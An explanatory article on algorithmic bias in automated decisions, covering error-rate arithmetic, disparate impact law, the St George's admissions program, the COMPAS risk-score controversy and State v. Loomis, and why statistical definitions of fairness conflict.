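# Algorithmic bias in automated decisions: documented cases, definitions of fairness, and who is held accountable

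## How automated decisions are made and how bias enters them

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or unfair treatment that arises when software makes decisions about people, or influences the officials and companies who make them. An automated decision system is any software that decides something about a person, or produces a score or flag that somebody acts on. Landlords, employers, courts, insurers, police and government agencies use such systems, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The organisation that uses a system on people (the deployer) has often bought it from another (the developer). *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, points out that the deployer then inherits many choices it did not make.

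### From past records to a decision

Credit scoring shows how automated decisions are usually made. Since the 1950s, American credit agencies have collected records of how people pay their bills and what they owe. A statistical program compares a person's record with the repayment history of people with similar profiles and scores how likely that person is to repay (Executive Office of the President, *Big Data*, 2014).

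The developer usually begins with records of past cases. Each record holds features, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as income or years in a job, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the developer wants to predict, such as default on a loan. Software searches the records for the combination of features that best separates cases with the outcome from cases without it. The result is a model, a formula that turns a new person's features into a risk score, which ranks people by their predicted chance of the outcome. The deployer then picks a threshold, the score above which it treats a person differently, and attaches an action to it, such as refusing the loan. Where to set the threshold depends on what a bad loan costs the lender and how much the lender minds turning away someone who would have repaid, so the data alone can't settle it.

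With a fixed rule, a programmer writes an instruction such as "refuse anyone whose monthly income is under three times the repayment", and the computer applies it to everyone. Somebody chose the figure three, and anyone who obtains the code can read and dispute it. With machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and the software derives the weights, so even the developer may struggle to explain why a feature has the weight it does. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, machine learning was attractive because the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s needed specialists to supply all the knowledge by hand, which was slow and expensive, and their true-or-false rules fitted real cases badly. Fixed rules are still used, and a bad one can do as much harm as a bad machine-learning model.

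Having a person make the final decision may not change the outcome much. Bank employees often make the final decision on a loan, and judges make it when they use COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. But people tend to follow a computer's advice, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that some people lack the time or context to question the advice, and that some find following it reduces their own responsibility.

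### Counting the errors

Suppose a lender wants to test its score, and so grants loans to 100 applicants whatever they scored. Two years later it compares the scores with what happened. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold (flagged) | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Score below the threshold | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Four rates follow from the table, and they differ mainly in what stands under the line of the fraction.

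- The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome: 20/100, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome: 12/80, or 15%.
- The false negative rate is the share that the score missed among people with the outcome: 8/20, or 40%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome: 12/24, or 50%.

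The score was correct for 80 people in 100, but predicting that nobody would default would have been correct for just as many. When an outcome is uncommon, overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a score predicts it.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the lender lowers it far enough to flag 20 more applicants, 4 of whom defaulted, the false negative rate falls from 40% to 20%. The false positive rate rises from 15% to 35%, and the positive predictive value drops to 36% (16 of 44).

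In ordinary business, the lender could not fill in the top row, because it would refuse those 24 people and never learn that 12 of them would have repaid. Such mistakes do not appear in the records that developers use to build the next model.

### What "bias" can mean

In statistics, bias is consistent error in one direction. A model that overstates the risk of every applicant from one town is biased in this sense, even if the lender refuses none of them.

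By "bias", journalists and campaigners more often mean unequal outcomes between groups. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants live north of a river and 50 live south, and the score flags 8 northerners (16%) and 16 southerners (32%). That gap exists whether or not the scores are accurate, and whether it is unfair depends on which formal definition of fairness is used.

Lawyers use "bias" to mean unlawful discrimination, which can occur even when predictions are accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in *Big Data* (2016) that a US lender may not refuse single people, or offer them worse terms than married people, even if its data show that single people repay less reliably. Doing so would be disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or, in lending, marital status.

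US law has a second category, disparate impact, for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The FTC's example is a lender that decides by postcode where particular ethnic groups live in particular postcodes. Nobody need have intended anything. In employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a claim runs in three steps:

1. The claimant shows that the practice falls disproportionately on a protected group.
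2. The employer may answer that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Credit law follows a similar pattern. If most of the southerners in the example belonged to one ethnic group, the 32% against 16% would be the start of a claim. The lender would reply that the score predicts default, and the argument would move to whether some other model predicts as well with a smaller gap. (Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate impact since 2025.)

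### How data mining discriminates without anyone intending it

The standard account of how such gaps arise is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2016). They argued that discrimination by data mining, the automated search for useful patterns in large datasets, is almost always a by-product of the process rather than a choice by the programmers. They had made the same argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015).

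Bias can enter through the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. An employer wants "good" employees, but software can only predict something measurable, so someone must decide whether "good" means high sales, long service or punctuality. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses punctuality as an example. If poorer people live further from the city centre and depend on unreliable transport, they will be late more often. If people with an immigrant background are also poorer on average, a model that predicts punctuality will score them lower, even when they do the job better. There are usually many defensible definitions of "good", and they affect groups differently, so Barocas and Selbst argued for comparing those effects before building a model.

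Training data may reflect past prejudice. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will reject them too. If managers have marked disabled workers down for equal work, the software cannot detect this because it treats the marks as accurate. Barocas and Selbst add in a footnote that a hostile workplace can depress people's actual performance, so that even honest records reflect the hostility. Samples can also be unrepresentative. Police who concentrate on certain neighbourhoods will record more crime there, and a model trained on their records will rate those neighbourhoods as more dangerous than they are.

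The choice of features can also introduce bias. Employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, which is free to observe but may reveal little about skill. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates, so a model that relies on reputation will overlook more of their capable members. More detailed features would fix this, but they cost money, and the expense is uneven across groups because a crude feature may be good enough for the majority but poor for everyone else.

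Proxies are harder to deal with because the model may be working as its developer intended. A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors. It dropped the feature because it knew that residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies kept it. Deleting race from the data does little good when several other columns contain much the same information. Barocas (2019) discusses this problem as "redundant encodings" in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. There is no agreed point at which a useful feature becomes too closely tied to a protected trait.

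Finally, an employer could do all this on purpose, searching for an innocent-looking proxy to hide discrimination. Barocas and Selbst thought this was less of a worry because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from hiding it in such an expensive way.

Their legal conclusion was pessimistic. They called a model that discriminates through proxies "too good" because it predicts something job-related, which is roughly what an employer must show at the second step of a claim. Models that discriminate because they are inaccurate look easier to challenge, since the obvious alternative is a repaired model. But there are no unbiased records to test a model against, and one tested against biased records will appear to perform well. An employer that bought the software may also have no access to the parts that need repair, which makes it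 hard to argue that the employer "refuses" to repair them. Unless somebody can show that the correlations are spurious, they wrote, Title VII "would appear to bless" the practice. They did not want employers to give up data mining, because there was already so much discrimination without it.

The alternative to a model is usually a person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) observed in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extraordinarily hard for the legal system to establish whether anyone has discriminated. A British case from the 1980s supports their point.

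### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's medical school in London had about 2,000 applicants a year and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. In the 1970s a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to do the initial screening, hoping to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it was doing all of the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and it gave women and people from ethnic minorities lower scores regardless of their academic record.

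Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial on the case by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), as many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. That is a large number for a school that held about 500 interviews a year. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the findings and revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The school also offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

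The editorial describes a program closer to a hand-built imitation of the selectors, though later writers often present it as a model that learned from biased training data. Either way, the program reproduced an existing bias. The label was the selectors' opinion, and nobody had checked whether the applicants they favored became better doctors. In American terms, this was disparate treatment, because origin and sex were used directly to calculate the score.

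St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster. The editorial called this "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it implied about the other schools. People had long suspected medicine of discriminating, but the proof came only from a program whose weights were written down. Even so, many of the staff who relied on the program did not know what it contained, and those who did know had failed to report the bias.

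### The American big-data reports, 2014–2016

The White House took up the subject about 25 years later as "big data", the term then used for datasets too large, varied or fast-moving for traditional methods. In January 2014 President Obama asked his counselor John Podesta for a 90-day review, which focused mainly on privacy. PBS reported that discrimination came up unexpectedly in meetings, when civil rights leaders described employers who map where applicants live and use that to rate them.

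The resulting report, published in May 2014, warned of "digital redlining", a term derived from banks' former practice of drawing lines around neighbourhoods where they would not lend. One of its examples was Street Bump, a phone app Boston had developed to detect potholes as people drive. Before launch, its developers realised that it would send repair crews to wealthier areas, where more people owned smartphones, so they gave it first to the city's road inspectors, who cover every district.

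Employers use E-Verify, a federal database, to check whether a new employee may legally work. A 2009 evaluation found that it at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3% of citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens. Initial mismatches then fell over five years by 60% for citizens and 30% for non-citizens. The Executive Office of the President rightly presented this as progress, but the smaller drop for non-citizens means that the relative gap between the two groups widened.

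These documents described specific benefits as well as risks. The White House reviewers expected civil rights groups to use the same techniques to detect and prove discrimination. The FTC's January 2016 report described schools that had used data to find pupils for advanced classes whom teachers' recommendations alone would have missed. It also described RiskView, a credit score that used professional licences and property records to assess people with little conventional credit history. The FTC feared that wrong predictions would shut people out of credit, education and jobs, and so perpetuate existing disparities. It urged companies to ask how representative their data were, whether their models accounted for bias, how accurate the predictions were, and whether relying on them raised fairness concerns. The report also noted that some participants thought these worries were overstated or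 not new.

A second White House report followed in May 2016, with case studies on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination* quotes the report as calling it a mistake to assume that big data techniques are objective because they are data-driven. The report also proposed using these techniques to detect bias and to extend credit to people with little credit history.

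New (2016), in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data*, welcomed the change of tone but complained that the 2014 report had relied almost entirely on hypothetical concerns. Good examples do seem to have been scarce, since the same story about commuting distance appears in Barocas and Selbst's testimony, the FTC's report and, according to Nextgov's *White House* (2016), the second White House report. But St George's and E-Verify were real cases, and evaluators of E-Verify had measured the working system's errors separately for each group.

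## COMPAS: risk scores for criminal defendants

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that American courts, jails and probation departments use to predict whether a person accused or convicted of a crime will be arrested again. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded its developer, Northpointe, in 1989 and sold it to a Canadian conglomerate in 2011. Northpointe now trades as equivant. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reported that COMPAS had assessed more than a million people since its launch in 1998.

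### The score and its use in Broward County

Staff answer 137 questions, some from criminal records and some by asking the defendant. Examples in *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 ProPublica article that made COMPAS famous, include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. No question asks about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score uses six inputs, and the vast majority of the questions are for a separate assessment of needs, such as housing or drug treatment. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company treats its formula as a trade secret.

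A COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10. It is a decile that ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, received separate scores for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court.

Broward's jails were often more than 85% full, and a court-appointed monitor had overseen them since 1994. In 2008, instead of building another jail, the sheriff's office decided to use COMPAS to find defendants it could safely release before trial. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after arrest and passed the results to the judges who decided on release. The system cost about $22,000 a year. It is unclear how much the scores influenced those judges. John Hurley, who presided over most of the release hearings, told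 ProPublica that he had found the scores helpful when he was new but had not relied on them for a couple of years.

ProPublica opened its article with two arrests. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. She had a juvenile record for misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the case that COMPAS is biased depends on the statistics.

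### ProPublica's study

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains how the reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them to court records running to 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

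They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, the period in Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. The reporters then set out to drop anyone they could not follow for two years, which left 7,214 people. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide told supervision agencies that both deserved more attention than low ones. These are the counts for Black and white defendants:

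| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

COMPAS overestimated risk more often for Black defendants, with a false positive rate of 45% (805 of 1,795), compared with 23% (349 of 1,488) for white defendants. It underestimated risk more often for white defendants, with a false negative rate of 48% (461 of 966), compared with 28% (532 of 1,901) for Black defendants.

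The reporters also used regression, a statistical method, to compare defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same record of later arrest. In this comparison, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

ProPublica called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61% of the people with medium or high scores were arrested again. The fair comparison for this figure, the positive predictive value, is the 45% of all defendants who were arrested again, which is the rate expected from picking people at random. Of the people flagged by the violence score, 20% were arrested for a violent crime, nearly twice the rate of about 11% in that sample as a whole.

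### What a score meant for each group

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. It mainly argued that ProPublica should have calculated errors from defendants' scores, not from whether they were later arrested, because a judge at a release hearing knows only the score. The judge needs to know how often people with that score go on to be arrested. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) had a new arrest. These positive predictive values were close, so COMPAS came near to predictive parity.

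Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. In the table, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If a score tracks risk at all, the group with the higher base rate will usually have more people above the threshold, including more who are never arrested again.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the company's criticisms point by point. Northpointe had objected that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positive rates. Combining them did raise the rates, but counting only high scores made the gap proportionally wider, at 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. ProPublica also argued, wrongly, that a white defendant with a medium or high score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own data, 59% of white defendants with such scores reoffended, compared with 63% of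 Black defendants. ProPublica had misinterpreted a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a score raises the odds of arrest above their starting level. A medium or high score raised the odds more for white defendants, but their odds had started lower.

The fullest independent reply came in September 2016 from two criminologists and an official of the federal courts, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and calculated how many in each band had a new arrest:

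| COMPAS band | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They also tested how well the score ranked people. When a defendant who had a new arrest was compared with a randomly chosen defendant who did not, the first had the higher score about 70% of the time (69% among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants). In a regression, the relationship between score and arrest did not differ significantly by race. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of arrest whatever the defendant's race.

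Rearrest rates within each risk band were only roughly equal for Black and white defendants. In the low band, Black defendants had new arrests six percentage points more often, and for violent arrests the gap in the high band was nine points (47% against 38%). Judged by arrests, the score therefore slightly understated the risk for Black defendants, which is the opposite of what ProPublica alleged. Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the two recidivism scales for people under supervision after conviction, and that this alone discredited a study of people awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scales on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county as to ProPublica.

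Both sets of figures are arithmetically correct and cover largely the same defendants. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive values, so more data from Broward County would not have settled which standard of fairness to use.

### The error in ProPublica's data

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the dataset that neither side had noticed by plotting the dates on which defendants were scored. The court records stopped on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have been followed for a full two years. ProPublica correctly removed the later defendants who had no new arrest, but kept the 998 who had one. This raised the two-year rearrest rate in its file from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%.

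The false positive rates did not change, because all 998 of the extra people had a new arrest. The false negative rates changed little, because the extra people had almost the same mix of scores as the others who were arrested again (62% had medium or high scores, against 63%). After the correction, the false negative rate was 28% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants, so ProPublica's central finding still held.

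The correction had a larger effect on the figures used to defend COMPAS. Positive predictive value, the share of defendants with medium or high scores who were arrested again, fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The gap between the races grew from about four points to six. Barenstein noted that Northpointe and Flores et al. had used ProPublica's files without noticing the error, so their published arrest rates were also too high.

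### Arrest as a measure of crime

All of these calculations count a new arrest as a new crime. But police leave many crimes unsolved, arrest some innocent people, and watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. ProPublica's definition included minor offences such as driving with an expired licence, where an arrest depends heavily on whether an officer stops the car.

In an invented example, 100 people in each of two groups have a score of 7, and 60 in each group commit another crime. If the police catch 50 of the offenders in the first group and 35 in the second, the recorded arrest rates will be 50% and 35%. The score would appear to understate the first group's risk, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. A developer who adjusted the score to fit the records would make it less fair.

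This is a particular problem for Flores and colleagues, because the standard tests for bias compare a score with the recorded outcome and so can't detect bias in the record itself. The three authors acknowledged that differences in arrest rates reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, since they too count an uncaught offender as someone who did not reoffend. ProPublica's reporters cited an earlier study of a rival score, whose authors suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. Nobody can work out how large the distortion is from arrest records alone.

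Arrests also affect the score, since COMPAS draws largely on criminal history. The computer scientist Julia Dressel told Popular Science, in *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, that Black Americans are more likely to have prior crimes on their record, and that this was the most likely cause of the unequal error rates. People whom the police have arrested more readily get higher scores, and if the police keep arresting them more readily, the new arrests appear to confirm those scores.

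### Lay people and a two-feature model

In 2018, Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people. They recruited 400 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real Broward defendants that listed their sex, age, current charge and previous offences, then predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The average participant was right 62% of the time. Pooling the answers raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

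They also built a model from just two features, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was about as accurate as COMPAS and, as Chicago Policy Review reported, almost identical in its bias. This suggests that age and criminal record are enough to produce the unequal error rates, without a hidden measure of race or questions about parents and friends.

The company replied that Dressel and Farid had wrongly said COMPAS used 137 inputs, when it used six. It also said they had probably tested their two-feature model on the same sample they used to build it, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Finally, it argued that matching a pooled crowd was evidence that COMPAS worked. The correction about the inputs is important if true, but it makes the result less surprising, since a score with six inputs has less of an advantage over one with two.

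Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, thought the experiment had made the task too easy for people. It gave them only the most relevant facts, told them after each answer whether they were right, and used a sample in which nearly half the defendants reoffended. When the researchers repeated it under similar conditions, they got much the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then tested predictions of violent arrests, which only 11% of the defendants had. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk.

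Predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would also have been right 89% of the time. A better test used fuller descriptions of offenders and another widely used score, the LSI-R. Of the offenders who later went back to prison, 58% were in the half that participants rated riskiest, little better than the 50% expected by chance, while 74% were in the half with the highest LSI-R scores. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed the new findings. Both experiments tested members of the public, so neither measured how well judges predict.

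### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin adopted COMPAS across its prison system in 2012, and its Department of Corrections attached the scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing. In 2013, a score helped change at least one sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Brennan testified at a later hearing that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

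Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, and the case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the COMPAS score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

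Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, which includes the right to be sentenced on accurate information. Earlier courts had held that a defendant must be able to see and dispute the report a sentence is based on. Loomis could see his scores, but because Northpointe kept its formula secret, he could not learn how it weighed the facts and so could not show that it had weighed them wrongly. His expert witness, David Thompson, said the court did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. Loomis also objected that a score based on groups could not support an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

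Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected these arguments for the court. She wrote that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that came with the report, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. He and the judge had seen the same document, she reasoned, so the judge had not relied on anything withheld from him. But Loomis's complaint was broader, because a defendant who knows that the file correctly lists 12 arrests still can't tell how many points those arrests added, or whether they should have added any.

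Loomis contended that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its point because the formula was secret. Bradley held that taking account of sex was acceptable because it made the score more accurate. ProPublica's data give her some support. In Broward, which did not use the version of COMPAS designed for women, 47.5% of high-scoring women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-scoring men.

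The court upheld the sentence on 13 July 2016, with limits on how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning, which should make five points:

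- The developer has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
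- COMPAS was meant for the Department of Corrections' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and its developer did not create it for sentencing.

The third warning drew partly on ProPublica's study, then seven weeks old. The fourth was an admission about a tool the state had already used for four years. Evidence from other states was mixed. New York had found the recidivism score satisfactory in 2012. Reviewers in California had been unable to recommend COMPAS in 2007, and a second study there in 2010 found that the general score met the usual standard of accuracy but the violence score did not.

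The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison, but may consider it when deciding whether that person can be supervised safely outside prison. For many defendants, those are the same decision. The trial judge had cited Loomis's score in making that decision, but the Supreme Court avoided the difficulty by accepting the judge's later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. A warning like this also doesn't tell judges how far to discount a score, and they may not change their decisions in response.

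### COMPAS and similar tools in 2026

COMPAS is still an equivant product, and *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a study of risk assessment tools, lists it among the most widely used in the United States. *Efficiency vs. Equity*, a review by Atkinson and Casagrande published in June 2026, found algorithmic risk scores in use in sentencing and corrections throughout the country. The tools differ widely between states and are often closed to public review. Despite advances in AI since 2016, they do not use large language models or other deep neural networks, partly because such systems are hard to interpret and need very large training sets. The simpler methods they use can pick up the same biases from historical records.

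Atkinson and Casagrande reviewed 56 studies published since 2015, and 79% of them concluded that AI and machine learning can or do contribute to bias in risk assessment. The most commonly cited causes were historical court records and features closely tied to race, sex or age. The reviewers cautioned that the result depends heavily on a few real-world datasets, especially the one from Broward County, Florida, which Barenstein had already described as perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Much of the agreement may therefore come from repeated analysis of the same few thousand people, whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014, rather than from independent evidence.

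## Why definitions of fairness conflict

ProPublica judged COMPAS by its error rates, and Northpointe judged it by what a score meant for each group. Each was applying a precise statistical definition of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven such definitions that compare predictions with actual outcomes. Nearly all of them conflict with one another when two groups have different base rates.

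### The main definitions

In the formulas below, a and b are two groups. Y = 1 means a person has the predicted outcome, such as a new arrest, and Y = 0 means the person does not. S is the score, and F means the score is above the threshold, so the person is flagged. P(F | Y = 0, a) is group a's false positive rate, the share of its members without the outcome who are flagged.

Many people's first complaint is that a system picks out one group more often than another. Statistical parity answers it by requiring the same share of each group to be flagged:

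P(F | a) = P(F | b)

Requiring similar selection rates across groups suits hiring and university admissions, where the institution may want this or the law may require it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found this requirement hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Hedden points out that even a perfect predictor would fail it whenever base rates differ between groups, because the predictor would flag exactly the people who have the outcome, and so would flag the groups at different rates.

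A defendant might complain instead that a score of 7 means one thing for her and another for a defendant of a different race. Calibration within groups rules this out. For every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) = s

The final "= s" means that the score equals the probability of the outcome, so 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. Chouldechova uses a weaker version without this requirement, and only that version could apply to COMPAS, whose scores are ranks from 1 to 10.

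Predictive parity makes the same demand of the flag, so that being flagged is equally strong evidence in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | F, a) = P(Y = 1 | F, b)

A calibrated score can fail this test because flagged members of one group may score far above the threshold while those of the other score only just above it.

ProPublica took up the complaint of people who were flagged as dangerous and then stayed out of trouble. Equal error rates means that such people, and those whom the score missed, make up the same shares in both groups:

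P(F | Y = 0, a) = P(F | Y = 0, b) and P(not F | Y = 1, a) = P(not F | Y = 1, b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this in 2016 under the name "equalized odds". They called the second half alone "equal opportunity" because the predicted outcome in lending or hiring is usually a good one, such as repaying a loan, and a miss means that someone who would have repaid was denied the loan.

These definitions all compare group averages, so they offer nothing to a person who says that somebody just like her was treated better. Dwork and colleagues had addressed that complaint in 2012 with the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. For any two people i and j, the difference in their chances of being flagged must be no larger than the distance between them:

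|P(F | i) − P(F | j)| ≤ d(i, j)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that the distance d has to come from outside the system and suit the particular task. Someone must decide, for instance, whether two applicants with the same grades from different schools are alike, and that is often the question in dispute.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, answers the person who says "this would not have happened to me if I were white". For a member of group a with recorded facts x, it requires

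P(F_a | x, a) = P(F_b | x, a)

where F_b means that the system would have flagged this same person had they belonged to group b. To work that out, the developer needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else in the record, such as schooling, address and arrests. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023) objects to imagining race switched while everything else stays the same, because that reduces race to skin colour. Letting the other facts change as well avoids this mistake, but then the answer depends on a causal model that nobody can fully check.

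The most obvious remedy is to leave the protected trait out of the formula. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this anti-classification in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Their main example against it is Broward County, where COMPAS overstated women's risk because it ignored sex. Women with a score of 7 were rearrested about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who detained everyone with a 7 would lock up women who posed less risk than some of the men who went free.

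### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova proved that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict by using only the two-by-two table that any flag produces. In a group of N people, write the four counts as letters:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | TN | FP |
| Outcome | FN | TP |

Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

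1. The number of people with the outcome is pN, and the number without it is (1 − p)N.
2. The score catches everyone with the outcome except those it misses, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
3. A share PPV of the flags are correct and a share 1 − PPV are wrong, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The false positive rate is FP divided by (1 − p)N. Substituting the first three lines, N cancels and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

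The Broward counts for medium or high scores give the following:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,901/1,795 = 1.059 | 805/1,369 = 0.588 | 1,369/1,901 = 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 966/1,488 = 0.649 | 349/505 = 0.691 | 505/966 = 0.523 | 0.235 |

The results necessarily match the 45% and 23% that ProPublica found, because the fractions cancel to 805/1,795 and 349/1,488, and the equation holds for any flag on any group.

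Suppose a developer adjusted COMPAS so that it had a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups. The last two factors would then be 0.667 and 0.65, and only the first would still differ. The false positive rate would be 1.059 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 46%, for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 28%, for white defendants. The score would correctly flag 1,236 Black defendants and wrongly flag 824 of the 1,795 who were not arrested again. It would correctly flag 628 white defendants and wrongly flag 419 of the 1,488 who were not arrested again. The gap would be 18 points, compared with 21 in the real data, so most of the disparity that ProPublica reported would remain.

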